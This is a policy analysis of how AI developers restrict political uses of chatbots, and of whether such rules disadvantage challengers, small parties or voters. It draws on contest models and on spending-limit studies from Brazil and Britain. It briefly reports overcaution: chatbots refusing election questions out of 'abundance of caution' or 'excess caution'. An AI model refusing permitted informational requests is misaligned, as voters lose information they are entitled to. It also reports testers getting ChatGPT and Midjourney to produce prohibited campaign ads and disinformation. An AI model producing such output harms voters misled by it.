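# Who Loses When AI Developers Restrict Political Uses of Their Models

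## What the developers' rules forbid, and what it means to lose by them

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok run on language models, which are systems trained on enormous amounts of text. Campaigns and voters can use them to draft a speech, translate a leaflet, sort survey results or explain what a ballot measure would do. The companies that make the models restrict some of these political uses. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, forbids anyone to produce campaign messages in bulk with its models, and in 2024 Google stopped its chatbot from answering many questions about elections. Such rules are worded the same for a sitting senator and a first-time candidate for a county board, but they may hurt the candidate more, because the senator already has a staff, a mailing list and a name that voters know.

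### From a written rule to a blocked request

A usage policy lists what a developer forbids its users to do. Everyone who uses the service accepts it, from people with a free app to software firms that build their own products on the model. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes how the company enforces its rules for Claude, its chatbot. During training, Anthropic rewards the model for replies that reflect the values the company wants. It then puts standing instructions, called a system prompt, before every conversation on its website. Separate automated programs called classifiers check for signs of a violation, and a team investigates coordinated abuse.

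Users who break the rules can lose their accounts. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, penalties range from a warning to termination, with slower or limited service in between. Users can also lose access under OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), and they can appeal. Google uses automated systems and human reviewers to detect misuse, according to the enforcement page for its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*.

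Users mostly encounter these rules as refusals. A refusal may come from the model's training or from a separate filter, and the user usually cannot tell which. Anthropic cautions that a block does not by itself mean the user broke a rule. Models also sometimes fulfill requests that the rules forbid. In 2024 the Mozilla Foundation used an ordinary ChatGPT Plus subscription to generate personalized campaign advertisements for the US election, which OpenAI's policy prohibited, in about five minutes. That was one informal test, on models that OpenAI has long since replaced, but where enforcement is weak, a rule binds mainly the people who have read it and choose to obey. A prominent campaign with a lawyer and a reputation to protect may feel bound by a rule that a volunteer in a school-board race has never seen.

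### Three kinds of rule

A use restriction forbids users from doing something political with the model, such as writing campaign texts in bulk. An answer restriction limits the chatbot's own replies. When an ordinary user asks about an election, the chatbot declines to answer or points them elsewhere, though the user has done nothing wrong by asking. A third kind of rule bans political advertisements inside a chatbot, so campaigns can't pay to appear alongside its answers.

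A use restriction takes away one way for a campaign to produce its messages, and an advertising ban takes away one place to run them. An answer restriction affects voters directly, and affects candidates only through what voters don't learn about them.

### Caution first, then some loosening

Few companies mentioned politics in their rules at first. In June 2023, the Bipartisan Policy Center's *A Look at the Political Policies of AI Tools* found that OpenAI and Anthropic banned campaigning and lobbying outright, while the rules for Google's chatbot and Meta's model had no political restrictions. That March, after a New York Times story about AI in campaigns, OpenAI had reworded its ban to cover a "high volume" of campaign material, a phrase it did not define. When the policy-data firm FiscalNote adopted OpenAI's tools, OpenAI had to make clear that they could be used for "grassroots advocacy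 campaigns" but not electoral ones. Futurism, citing the news site Semafor, called this the first known case of OpenAI policing how another company advertised OpenAI's technology.

The developers gave their reasons as the 2024 elections approached. OpenAI wrote that it was still working out how effective its tools might be for "personalized persuasion", and that it would not let people build campaign applications with them until it knew more. It soon enforced this rule against Dean.Bot, a chatbot that imitated a long-shot presidential candidate. Google's *How we're approaching the 2024 U.S. elections* promised to restrict election answers "out of an abundance of caution", and the company later extended the restriction to the AI summaries in its search results and to image generation. Midjourney, an image generator company with eleven employees, had no political rule in mid-2023 but later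 blocked pictures of Joe Biden and Donald Trump. PBS's *AI image generator Midjourney blocks images of Biden and Trump* reported that its chief executive, David Holz, called the measure temporary and conceded that "this moderation stuff is kind of hard". Weeks before the block, a campaign group, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, had got Midjourney to produce election disinformation in 65 percent of its attempts, the worst result among the tools it tested. GZERO Media's *Midjourney quiets down politics* gave a simpler explanation, that the company did not want the job of judging political speech.

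Since 2025, Anthropic has narrowed its ban, and Google's chatbot has begun to answer election questions again. OpenAI has kept its restriction on campaign messages and now says this gives the public and governments more time to adapt to AI. None of these reasons concerns the balance between candidates.

### OpenAI: speeches but no emails

OpenAI's rule is the strictest among the makers of the leading chatbots, but its documents do not quite match. The usage policies in force since November 20, 2026 forbid "political campaigning", along with lobbying, election interference and "demobilization", which means discouraging people from voting. Taken alone, the ban on "political campaigning" would rule out help with a speech. A help page, OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, narrows the ban to what the company calls scaled campaign messaging, which is text, audio or images produced or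 distributed in bulk that argue, openly or by implication, for or against a candidate, a party or a ballot measure. Bernard (2026) pointed out the same mismatch in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*.

Campaign staff may still use ChatGPT for what OpenAI calls human-directed work. This includes memos, event logistics, budgets, compliance paperwork, poll summaries and analysis of data for trends. If a person will deliver the results, staff may also have it draft or edit speeches, scripts and talking points, and brainstorm slogans. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) adds translation and "everyday writing" to the permitted tasks.

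The rules forbid using the models to produce most of what a modern campaign sends out: emails, texts, direct messages, robocalls, push notifications, social media posts and personalized advertisements. OpenAI forbids messages written for individuals or for segments of the electorate even if a person reads each one before it goes out. The rules also forbid using the models to decide which voter or donor should get which message, to run a public chatbot for a campaign, or to feed campaign text into another company's distribution tool. These limits apply to every user, including people who have no connection with a campaign.

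So the restriction depends on how words reach voters, and mostly not on whether they are true. A candidate may ask ChatGPT to sharpen a speech and then read it to two thousand people, but having it turn the same speech into an email for two hundred supporters appears to break the rule. A campaign may use the model to chart turnout by neighborhood, but not to choose which residents to text.

OpenAI does not say how many messages count as "scaled", just as it set no number for "high volume" in 2023. It tells campaigns to ask whether they are building a workflow that creates or adapts such messages or automates their distribution. The definition also depends on whether a message is advocacy, which may matter more for the balance between candidates. A legislator's official newsletter about a new bridge does not ask for anyone's vote, but it keeps the legislator's name in front of voters at public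 expense. It is unclear whether OpenAI would treat that as implied advocacy. If it would not, the rule has a gap that only officeholders can use.

OpenAI began showing advertisements to some ChatGPT users in 2026 and refused political ones from the start. Its *Ad policies* (2026) exclude advertisements for or against candidates, parties, public policies and positions on contested social issues. They also exclude appeals to vote and advertisements from government bodies, even public service announcements, so an officeholder cannot advertise through an agency's publicity budget. OpenAI keeps all advertisements away from conversations that involve political advocacy or persuasion. The ban denies campaigns a new channel without removing an existing one, and its effect depends on who would have bought the space.

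### Anthropic: from campaigning to deception

Anthropic also used to prohibit all campaign and lobbying content. It explained in its *Usage policy update* (2025), published in August and effective September 15, that it had done so because nobody knew how AI-generated material would affect democratic processes. Users had told the company that the ban also got in the way of policy research, civic education and political writing. The new version prohibited uses that were deceptive or disruptive to democratic processes. It kept one restriction that also applied to honest campaigns, a ban on voter and campaign targeting, which covered personalized appeals based on data about individuals.

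ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, an entry in an archive of company terms, dates the current version to November 12, 2026, and no longer lists voter targeting among the forbidden uses. Anthropic still prohibits automated calls or messages to voters at scale if they conceal their artificial origin. It also prohibits fabricated endorsements, false information about candidates or voting procedures, and deception or intimidation to keep people from voting. Chatbots that talk to the public must disclose that they are AI. The general clauses on spam and private data could still apply to a careless texting operation. But a campaign that is honest about what it sends may now do with Claude much of what OpenAI forbids with ChatGPT, and Anthropic counts "creating campaign content" among the legitimate requests in its own tests.

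### Google, Meta, xAI and Midjourney

Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) forbids spam, undisclosed impersonation and misleading claims about democratic processes where the purpose is to deceive, but it does not ban campaigning. A campaign could generate five hundred truthful variants of a fundraising email without breaking the policy, provided that it does not send them as spam or pass them off as purely human work.

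xAI, the company that launched Grok, now publishes its terms under the name SpaceXSI. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) contains nothing on campaigns either, though it prohibits deceptive impersonation, fake accounts and fabricated endorsements. Fortune (2024) recalled that Elon Musk promoted Grok as a chatbot that would answer "spicy questions" that most other AI systems reject. Bernard cites a San Francisco Standard report that Grok will readily endorse candidates.

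Meta runs social networks as well as a chatbot. The election plan that Meta (2026) published in February deals with Facebook and Instagram, where political advertisers must disclose certain uses of AI and may not launch new advertisements in the last week before the election. It contains no rule on what a campaign may do with the Meta AI chatbot. Bernard found no election safeguards for Meta's models beyond a ban on disinformation in the terms for Llama. Llama is an open-weight model, which means that anyone can download its files and run it on their own computer, without an account that Meta could suspend. Meta's *Acceptable Use Policy* for the model gives an email address for reporting violations.

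Midjourney is the exception in this group. Its *Community Guidelines* forbid using images for political campaigns or to try to influence an election, and a September 2026 copy preserved in ConductAtlas' *Midjourney Community Guidelines* still contains the ban. Unlike OpenAI, Midjourney makes no allowance for small quantities, so even a candidate who makes a single poster breaks the rules. Bernard notes that Perplexity, one of the smaller chatbot companies, also prohibits campaign use.

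### Answering voters again

Answer restrictions have loosened further than use restrictions, with some reversals. States United recorded in *AI and Elections* that from about February 2, 2026, Google's AI search feature replaced written summaries with lists of links, more noticeably on elections than on other subjects. Bernard found that by June both Gemini and AI Mode (the chatbot inside Google's search engine) were responding to election questions, while the default search page still left AI text out. In September, Google announced in *How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections* (Richardson, 2026) that polling places, registration deadlines and live results would appear across all of these products. OpenAI has connected ChatGPT to voting information from the nonprofit Democracy Works and to vote counts from the Associated Press. Claude shows a banner that sends users to the same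 nonprofit's website.

In the last week of October, Google's AI Mode would not tell American users who had won the 2020 presidential election. Gemini named Biden when Katz (2026) compared the two in *Google's AI Mode Won't Say Who Won 2020 Election, but Gemini Will*. AI Mode also answered journalists who connected through Taiwan, France or Canada. Google blamed a "technical gap" in the way the system checked older results, and AI Mode was answering the question again within a day of the first complaints. Molloy (2026), in *Why Wouldn’t Google’s AI Mode Say Who Won the 2020 Election?*, found that explanation plausible but noted that nobody outside Google could confirm it. Researchers who count refusals have the same problem, because their totals mix refusals caused by deliberate rules, faults and excess caution, and the chatbot does not label the cause.

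### Who might lose, and compared with what

A candidate or party loses by a rule if it leaves them with fewer votes or a smaller chance of winning than they would have had without it. A voter loses if it leaves them with poorer information. A rule's effect is asymmetric if it hurts some candidates or parties more than others. In a race between two people, only that difference changes the margin. For example, if one candidate loses a thousand votes because of a rule and the other loses two hundred, the margin shifts by eight hundred.

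There are several candidates for the role of loser:

- Challengers, who run against an incumbent, the person already in the office. Holding the office brings extra votes by itself, which political scientists call the incumbency advantage. A challenger has to introduce a new name to the public, and cheap messages are one way to do it.
- Poorly funded campaigns, especially in down-ballot races such as those for state legislatures. They have the least money for substitutes, such as the writers and consultants who could do by hand what the model would have done. Many belong to challengers, but a wealthy challenger can outspend an incumbent, so money and office need separate treatment.
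- Small parties. The press gives them little coverage, and a chatbot that declines election questions will not mention them either.
- One side of politics. If one party's campaigns have taken up AI faster, a ban takes more from them, and uneven refusals or enforcement could have the same result under a neutral text. Conservatives in the United States already accuse AI companies of bias. Bernard observes that OpenAI and Anthropic both count a refusal to discuss certain political topics as a fault when they measure bias in their models.
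- Voters who rely on chatbots. About half of American adults report using them, according to McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. In a Rainey Center poll, which Campaigns & Elections' *OpenAI Outlines Election Safeguards Ahead of Midterms* reported, around one voter in five had used AI to learn about politics or decide how to vote, or said they might. A refusal does not always leave such people worse off. Nix (2026), in *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help*, reported a study in which nearly a third of chatbots' answers about voting were incomplete or out of date.

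How much any of them loses depends on what the restriction is compared with. Suppose a challenger for a state legislature has two volunteers and is running against an incumbent with a paid staff. If every developer adopted OpenAI's rule and enforced it, both campaigns would go back to writing emails by hand. With no restriction, the challenger would have a model's help, but so would the incumbent, who might gain more from it by using it with a longer mailing list and better data. On that comparison, it is not obvious which of the two the rule hurts.

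The loss is smaller and more definite when measured against a narrower rule, such as Anthropic's. Both companies forbid fake endorsements and disguised mass messages, so the loss is only the value of honest bulk messaging, which Anthropic allows and the other company does not.

The situation in late 2026 is closest to a third case, in which only some developers adopt the restriction. If OpenAI turns the challenger away, the volunteers can switch to Claude, Gemini, Grok or a downloaded open-weight model. They may have to pay for another subscription, spend some hours learning the new tool, and perhaps accept weaker output. That loss may be small, but it can still fall unevenly, since a professional consultant will know which company permits what, while a volunteer may give up at the first refusal. The ability to switch also limits what one can infer from election law, because a legal spending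 limit binds every candidate in a race and no candidate can escape it by changing suppliers.

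## Theory: what happens to a contest when one campaign tool is limited

Economists often model an election campaign as a contest in which each candidate pays to campaign and the result depends on how much each campaigns relative to the others. They have used these models mostly to study spending limits, but the same equations can show who loses when candidates may spend as much as before but can't use one tool. A spending limit holds back whoever would have spent the most, often the incumbent, whereas a use restriction makes campaigning more expensive for everyone who was using the tool and can hurt either candidate.

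### How the contest works

Avis, Ferraz and colleagues (2017) built the model in *Money and Politics* to interpret a reform that limited spending in Brazilian mayoral elections. Stricter limits lowered reelection rates there, according to the published version (Avis, Ferraz and colleagues, 2022). In the model, a candidate's effectiveness, *a*, is how far a unit of money moves voters, and *c* is the burden of raising a unit of money. Effectiveness is higher for candidates whom voters already find appealing, so the economists also call it popularity.

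A candidate can spend through two channels. Formal spending, *x*, goes through the books and is subject to the limit. Informal spending, *z*, is unreported and unlimited, and covers anything from hours spent on the candidate's own social media accounts to buying votes. It works less well, so its effectiveness, *b*, is lower than *a*. A candidate's effective input is *y* = *ax* + *bz*, and the candidate's vote share is that input divided by everyone's:

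*s* = *y* / *Y*, where *Y* is the sum of all the candidates' inputs.

Each candidate wants to maximize their vote share minus the cost of raising money, with the whole vote worth 1. Because formal spending works better, candidates spend informally only after reaching the limit on formal spending. Avis and colleagues prove that there is exactly one Nash equilibrium, a set of spending levels at which no candidate would gain by changing their own.

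According to the *Online Appendix for "Money and Politics"* by Avis, Ferraz and colleagues, lowering a spending limit reduces *Y*, the total amount of campaigning, if at least one candidate is spending right up to the limit. Candidates who were below the limit gain votes, and those who were at it lose votes as a group, though an individual in that group can still gain.

The limit also affects who runs. A potential candidate enters the race only if *a*/*c* is greater than *Y*, so when the others campaign less, people who are less popular or find it harder to raise money can enter.

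### Two candidates and a new tool

The relevant quantity for a tool such as a language model is the cost of one unit of effective campaigning, *k* = *c*/*a*. If AI takes a minute to draft a fundraising email that used to take a volunteer an hour, *k* falls.

With two candidates and no spending limit, the vote shares follow in a few lines. One more unit of input raises a candidate's share by (1 − *s*)/*Y*, which is small for a candidate who already has most of the vote, and small for everyone when there is a lot of campaigning. The candidate stops when that gain equals the cost, *k*, so 1 − *s* = *kY*. Adding the two candidates' equations gives 1 = (*k*₁ + *k*₂)*Y*. Putting the resulting *Y* back into the first candidate's equation gives

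*s*₁ = *k*₂ / (*k*₁ + *k*₂).

Suppose that the incumbent has a *k* of 1 and the challenger a *k* of 2, perhaps because the incumbent can raise money more easily. The challenger then gets a third of the vote. Dividing the average *c* by the average *a* that Avis and colleagues estimated for Brazil gives challengers a *k* about 2.3 times that of incumbents, so a gap of this size is plausible.

AI then lowers both costs. The table shows how this affects the challenger under different assumptions about the savings. The percentages are invented for illustration.

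| Situation | Incumbent's *k* | Challenger's *k* | Challenger's vote share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, or a ban that both obey without substitutes | 1 | 2 | 33.3% |
| AI saves the incumbent 10% and the challenger 40% | 0.9 | 1.2 | 42.9% |
| AI saves the incumbent 40% and the challenger 10% | 0.6 | 1.8 | 25.0% |
| AI saves both 40% | 0.6 | 1.2 | 33.3% |
| Ban, but the incumbent keeps a 30% saving through substitutes | 0.7 | 2 | 25.9% |
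| Ban, but the challenger ignores it and keeps a 40% saving | 1 | 1.2 | 45.5% |

A ban on AI lowers the challenger's vote share by 9.5 points if AI helps the challenger more, and raises it by 8.3 points if AI helps the incumbent more. If AI saves both candidates the same percentage, the ban changes only how much campaigning voters see.

In this model, a candidate gains an advantage from AI only by saving a larger percentage of the cost of reaching each voter than the opponent does. An incumbent who sends ten times as many emails as the challenger will save more money with AI, but the larger total is not an advantage in itself. A mailing list or voter file would be an advantage if it let the incumbent save a larger share of the cost per voter.

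### When one side has a substitute

The last two rows of the table are probably closer to real campaigns, where a ban seldom returns every candidate to where they were before AI. Suppose AI had saved both candidates 40 percent. That saving favored neither candidate, and a ban that left both without a substitute wouldn't either. But if the incumbent can recover a 30 percent saving by using paid writers or another developer's model, and the challenger has no substitute, the challenger falls from 33.3 to 25.9 percent.

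A ban can also help the challenger. If the incumbent obeys it and the challenger's volunteers don't, the challenger rises to 45.5 percent, which is higher than when both sides were free to use AI.

In general, a ban raises each candidate's campaign costs by some factor, after allowing for substitutes, and the candidate whose costs rise by the larger factor loses votes to the other. Whether a use restriction hurts challengers therefore depends on whose costs the tool had lowered most and who can replace it. If every campaign can switch models cheaply, costs barely rise and hardly anyone loses. Surveys and case studies are needed to find out which campaigns have such substitutes.

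The informal channel in the Brazilian model works the same way. A ban on a tool sets the limit on the better channel to zero, so a candidate who still campaigns must rely entirely on the worse one, and *k* rises from *c*/*a* to *c*/*b*. The ban does little harm to a candidate whose second-best method is nearly as good as the best.

### Why a spending limit works differently

In the earlier race without AI, *a* is set to 1 for both candidates, so money and effective input are the same. The incumbent would spend 0.222 and the challenger 0.111. If a law limited each of them to 0.15, only the incumbent would have to cut back, because the challenger was already below the limit.

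The challenger's condition, 1 − *s* = *kY*, still holds. The incumbent's share, 1 − *s*, is now 0.15/*Y*, and *k* is 2, so 0.15/*Y* = 2*Y* and *Y* = 0.274, down from 0.333. The incumbent's share drops from 66.7 to 54.8 percent. The challenger spends slightly more than before, 0.124, because the race is closer and each extra unit wins more votes.

The limit did this without changing anyone's costs. It constrained only the heavier spender, whereas a ban on a tool affects light and heavy users alike. Evidence that spending limits help challengers therefore cannot simply be applied to AI rules.

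Sending even two hundred emails seems to break OpenAI's ban on bulk messages, and almost any campaign sends that many. The ban would act much like a spending limit, and would tend to favor the challenger, if the largest campaigns were the only ones that sent enough to break it.

Substitutes weaken a spending limit too. If the informal channel is 80 percent as effective as the formal one, the incumbent spends the permitted 0.15 and then keeps campaigning informally at a cost of 1.25 per unit instead of 1. The cost of the last unit determines the vote shares, so the incumbent gets 2/(2 + 1.25), or 61.5 percent, and more than half of the limit's effect disappears.

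The two kinds of rule also affect newcomers differently. Under the entry condition with *a* set to 1, a third candidate will run only if their *k* is below 1/*Y*. That threshold is 3 without AI or a limit, and the spending limit raises it to 3.65. A small-party candidate with a *k* of 3.2 would therefore stay out of the original race but enter the one with the spending limit.

AI could have brought the same small-party candidate into the race. Suppose it saves the incumbent 10 percent and the challenger 40 percent. Both then campaign harder, and a newcomer needs a *k* below 2.1 to enter. If AI also saves the small-party candidate 40 percent, their *k* is 1.92, just low enough to enter, and they get about 4.5 percent of the vote. A ban would make the other two campaign less, but it would also raise the small-party candidate's *k* back to 3.2, and they would stay out. If AI had saved the small-party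 candidate only 10 percent, they would have stayed out with or without the ban.

### What if voters barely notice?

All of this assumes that campaigning changes votes. Economists call the voters in these models "impressionable", and none of them has permanently decided how to vote. If AI-written messages persuade no one and bring in no donations, neither candidate loses anything from a ban on them.

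In most elections, many voters do not respond to campaigning. If only a fifth of the electorate is open to persuasion, the 9.5 points that the challenger lost in the example become 1.9 points of the whole vote. The savings in the table are also very generous, because they apply to the entire cost of campaigning. AI can write a leaflet, but the campaign still has to pay for printing, postage and venue hire. If AI cut the challenger's total costs by 5 percent and the incumbent's by 1 percent, the challenger's share among persuadable voters would rise from 33.3 to 34.3 percent. The examples can therefore show the direction of an effect, but estimating its size requires data.

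In the model, every unit of campaigning also costs the same. Switching to a new tool is more like a one-time cost, which stays the same however many messages the campaign sends. That cost would not change how hard a candidate campaigns after deciding to run, but it could deter someone who was unsure about running.

### An incumbent who starts ahead

A more serious problem is that no candidate so far starts the race better known, except in the sense that a popular candidate gets more out of each unit of money. Real incumbents have name recognition before they spend anything. *Incumbency Advantage in an Electoral Contest* (Cole, Pastine and Pastine, 2018) adds this advantage to a contest of the same form by giving the incumbent some free visibility from press coverage. The shares in this contest are each candidate's chance of winning.

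A modest amount of free coverage for the incumbent makes no difference to the result, because the incumbent spends less and ends up with the same total visibility. Cole and colleagues therefore find that a change that affects both candidates' costs equally leaves their chances of winning the same.

That holds only while the incumbent is still spending something. In the example with costs of 1 and 2, the incumbent wants 0.222 units of input. If press coverage supplies 0.3, the incumbent stops campaigning and the challenger gets 22.5 percent. If AI then cuts both candidates' costs by 40 percent, the challenger campaigns harder, the incumbent has to start spending again, and the challenger returns to 33.3 percent. A ban on AI would raise both costs by the same factor, but it would still take almost 11 points from the challenger, because the incumbent was not relying on paid campaigning.

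So the finding that equal savings make a ban neutral holds only if the incumbent has to campaign. A rule that makes all campaigning more expensive helps a safe incumbent whom everybody knows, at almost no expense to that incumbent.

### When the highest spender takes everything

In the models so far, a little more campaigning gains a candidate a few more votes or a slightly better chance of winning. Other economists assume that the candidate who campaigns more wins outright, and under that assumption limits can have quite different effects.

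Che and Gale's 1998 paper *Caps on Political Lobbying* models two lobbyists competing for a political favor, such as a government contract. The higher spender gets it, and the loser doesn't get their money back. Suppose the favor is worth 2 to the first lobbyist and 1 to the second. Without a limit, the first wins 75 percent of the time, and the two together spend 0.75 on average. A limit anywhere between 0.5 and 1 changes neither figure. Below 0.5, both spend exactly the permitted amount, and each wins half the time. At a limit of 0.45, they spend 0.9 in total, more than they would without a limit.

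Doubling the value of the prize has the same effect on a candidate as halving their costs. The incumbent with a *k* of 1 would therefore win 75 percent of such contests against the challenger with a *k* of 2. The challenger's chance rises from 25 to 37.5 percent if the challenger gets the larger saving from AI, and falls to 16.7 percent if the incumbent does. These changes are in the same direction as those in the table.

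Che and Gale assume a limit that nobody can get around. Kaplan and Wettstein, in a comment also titled *Caps on Political Lobbying*, point out that many limits are softer. After Ehud Barak won the 1999 Israeli election, for example, his party had to pay a $3.2 million fine for breaking a spending limit. Kaplan and Wettstein find that when contestants can exceed a limit at extra cost, or by less efficient means, spending falls but the chances of winning stay the same. However, they assume that both sides face the same extra cost. A developer's rule is a soft limit of this kind as long as other models are available, and whether it changes the chances of winning depends on whether both campaigns can get around it equally well.

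The odds are even under Che and Gale's tight limit because the two sides tie, and a tie is easily broken. Pastine and Pastine (2012), in *Incumbency advantage and political campaign spending limits*, give the incumbent a head start with voters to examine a dispute between two US Supreme Court justices. In 2003 Antonin Scalia wrote that "any restriction upon a type of campaign speech" tends to favor incumbents, even if both sides could have used that type of speech. John Paul Stevens answered that incumbents raise money more easily, so there was no solid reason to condemn limits as a way for incumbents to protect themselves.

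If a dollar buys the same amount of support for both candidates, Pastine and Pastine agree with Scalia. Suppose the incumbent's head start is worth 0.2 and the spending limit is 0.5. The challenger can score at most 0.5, which the incumbent can match by spending 0.3. The limit therefore restrains only the challenger, no matter how much better the incumbent is at raising money.

A limit can help the challenger only if the challenger gets more support out of each dollar than the incumbent does, the incumbent's head start is small, and the limit is not too tight. There is some reason to expect the first condition to hold, since advertising gives an unknown candidate name recognition that a famous one already has. If a dollar does 50 percent more for the challenger and the head start is again 0.2, a binding limit favors the challenger when it is above 0.4 and the incumbent when it is below.

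Pastine and Pastine (2009) found something similar for lobbying, where a tighter limit makes a politician more likely to enact the policy they would have chosen without lobbying. Restricting persuasion tends to favor whoever is ahead before it starts.

Their 2012 formulas also apply to a ban on a tool, and the result is worse for challengers than in the vote-share model. With costs of 1 and 2 and a head start of 0.2, the challenger wins 21 percent of the time. If AI cuts both costs by 40 percent, that rises to 23.6 percent, because cheaper campaigning makes the head start easier to overcome. An even-handed ban on AI therefore lowers the challenger's chance of winning by 2.6 percentage points, even if the incumbent isn't famous enough to stop campaigning.

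How much weight this deserves is debatable. As Cole and colleagues object, one extra dollar does not turn a certain loser into a certain winner, and their model, in which the chance of winning rises gradually with spending, seems more realistic. But in both models, a head start never makes an even-handed ban better for the challenger, and sometimes makes it worse.

The same applies to small parties. Pastine and Pastine doubt that lower spending limits would help small and new parties compete, as a 2007 report commissioned by the British prime minister Tony Blair suggested they might. They argue that a small party usually has to outspend a large one just to catch up. A ban on cheap messages could therefore hurt a small party even if it raised every party's costs by the same percentage.

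## Natural experiments: limits on campaign spending

Americans have argued since the 1970s about whether spending limits protect incumbents. The main evidence that they do came from the political scientist Gary Jacobson's *The Effects of Campaign Spending in Congressional Elections* (1978). Challengers who spent more won clearly more votes, while incumbents who did so seemed to gain little. Jacobson reasoned that voters already know the incumbent, whereas a challenger has to pay to become known. If so, a low limit on both candidates' spending would reduce the challenger's vote more than the incumbent's.

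One weakness of the comparison is that incumbents spend most when they are in trouble, so their heavy spending often accompanies a poor result without causing it. Money can also help a candidate before it is spent. Harvey (2019), in *Is Campaign Spending a Cause or an Effect?*, points out that a rival may stay out of a race on learning how much a candidate has available. Later researchers disagreed about how much more challengers gain from their spending than incumbents do.

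Even if Jacobson was right about that, it also matters which candidates would have spent more than the limit. To find out, researchers have looked for natural experiments, in which a legal formula or a court ruling gave similar places different limits.

### Brazil: towns on either side of a line

After a major corruption scandal, Brazil's Congress passed a law in 2015 that limited what candidates for mayor could spend. Each town's limit was 70 percent of the most that any candidate there had spent in the 2012 election, or 100,000 reais (about $30,000), whichever was higher. The 70 percent rule therefore set the limit only in towns where the top spender had spent more than 142,857 reais, since 70 percent of that amount is 100,000.

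The limits would have risen smoothly from that point, but the law's inflation adjustment raised the 100,000-real minimum by 8 percent and the other limits by almost 34 percent. A town whose biggest spender in 2012 spent just under 142,857 reais therefore got a limit of about 108,000, while a town just above that amount got about 134,000, nearly a quarter more.

Avis and colleagues compared towns just above and just below the line. Nobody in 2012 could have known that campaign spending that year would determine the limits in 2016, so the two groups of towns should otherwise have been similar. The economists checked 18 characteristics and found a jump at the line only in population, which they adjusted for. Brazil's Supreme Court had also banned corporate donations, but that ban applied to every town.

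In their December 2017 working paper, they report that towns with the lower limit had 0.26 more candidates on average, an increase of 9 percent. Candidates' average assets were 40 percent higher in the towns with the higher limit. Of the mayors who were allowed another term, 23 percent won one under the lower limit, and the share was 11 percentage points higher under the higher limit. Many of these mayors did not run again. Among those who did, the gap was 16 points.

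The version published in 2022 has the same main findings, and its online appendix shows how robust they are. In towns where the mayor could run again, the higher limit reduced the number of candidates by 0.26 to 0.42, depending on the statistical method. In a different specification covering all towns, the reduction was only 0.13 to 0.25, and half of the estimates were not statistically significant. The effect on incumbents looks more robust. The working paper had found it only among mayors who raised little from corporations in 2012, but in the appendix the higher limit raised reelection rates by 12 to 18 percentage points both for those mayors and for mayors who had relied more on corporate money.

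Small parties also seem to have benefited from the lower limit. In towns where the mayor could run again, they supplied about 42 percent of the other candidates under the lower limit, and 5 to 7 percentage points less under the higher one. It is less certain that they also won more votes, because that result depends on the method used. These findings are some evidence against Pastine and Pastine's doubts about spending limits and small parties.

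Spending records show that the limit mainly restrained mayors. Where the limit was higher, mayors spent about 10,300 reais more. Their challengers together spent about 1,100 reais more, which could easily be due to chance.

Jacobson's pattern did appear in Brazil. Avis and colleagues estimate that 1 percent more spending raised a challenger's vote share by 0.74 percent and an incumbent's by 0.64 percent. They attribute the difference to incumbents having already spent more, since incumbents would have gained more than challengers from spending the same amount. So challengers can gain more than incumbents from each additional real and still benefit from a limit, provided that it mostly restricts the incumbent's spending.

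New candidates accounted for about half of the incumbents' losses. The economists used their contest model to simulate cutting the limit from 100,000 to 50,000 reais. In the simulation, the average incumbent lost 6 percentage points of the vote, but only 3 if no new candidates could enter. With a cut to 25,000 reais, the loss was 14 points, and new entrants accounted for 57 percent of it. A similar limit might therefore hurt incumbents much less in a two-party system, where few new candidates appear.

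The simulation is less informative about very low limits, because the model leaves out the votes a well-known mayor would get without campaigning. The comparison between towns doesn't establish the effect of very low limits either, because even the lower limit was fairly generous. The average candidate under it spent about 58,000 reais, little more than half the amount allowed.

A spending limit might also push candidates toward free substitutes. In the working paper, candidates under the lower limit were 6 percentage points more likely to have a Facebook page and posted more often. In the published appendix, the gap is only 2 or 3 points and no longer statistically significant.

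### A century of British limits, and Canada's formula

Britain has limited what parliamentary candidates may spend since 1883. Fouirnaies (2020), in *How Do Campaign Spending Limits Affect Elections?*, gathered the spending returns of more than 70,000 candidates from 1885 to 2019. The legal formula allowed a fixed sum plus an amount for each voter, and for much of the period it was more generous in the mostly rural counties than in the mostly urban boroughs. Reforms in 1917, 1929 and 1948 cut the limits more in counties than in boroughs. Fouirnaies could therefore test whether county elections then changed in ways that borough elections did not, after allowing for the number of voters.

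Higher limits meant fewer candidates and a larger advantage for incumbents. An earlier version, *How Do Campaign Spending Limits Affect Electoral Competition?* (2016), estimates these effects using data on 58,000 candidates up to 2010. For every extra £100,000 that the law allowed, in 2018 prices, the average campaign spent £43,000 more, 0.3 to 0.4 fewer candidates ran, and the incumbent's share of the vote rose by almost 15 points. But £100,000 is more than twice the average limit over the period, which was £38,000. On the same estimate, an extra £10,000 would add about 1.5 points to the incumbent's share.

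Part of that gain may come from having fewer opponents. Fouirnaies also followed individual candidates before and after they held a seat, which comes closer to measuring the incumbency advantage. Holding the seat added about 2.5 points on average, and another 2 when the limit was £100,000 higher. The effect of a higher limit is in the same direction as the earlier gain but far smaller.

The method works only if nothing else affected counties and boroughs differently at the time of the reforms. Members of Parliament justified the reforms by pointing to better transport and communications in the countryside, which could have changed rural elections on their own. The results held when Fouirnaies allowed for separate long-term trends in the two kinds of constituency. A partisan motive also seems unlikely, because the Liberals, the Conservatives and Labour each introduced one of the three reforms.

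Higher limits made campaigns more expensive, mostly through extra advertising, and mainly disadvantaged Labour candidates. In the data up to 2010, Conservative and Liberal candidates spent about 70 pence more for each extra pound allowed, while Labour candidates spent only 30 pence more. But which party benefits depends on who has money. Fisher found in *Party finance* that Labour was best placed to use the increased limits in the 2024 election, when the Conservatives and Liberal Democrats were much worse off than in 2019.

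British limits also restrain fewer candidates than they once did. According to CEPR, a network of economists, candidates spent on average 75 percent of the legal maximum between 1885 and 1911, but about a third in recent elections. Estimates based on reforms from the first half of the twentieth century may therefore overstate the effect of changing the limit now.

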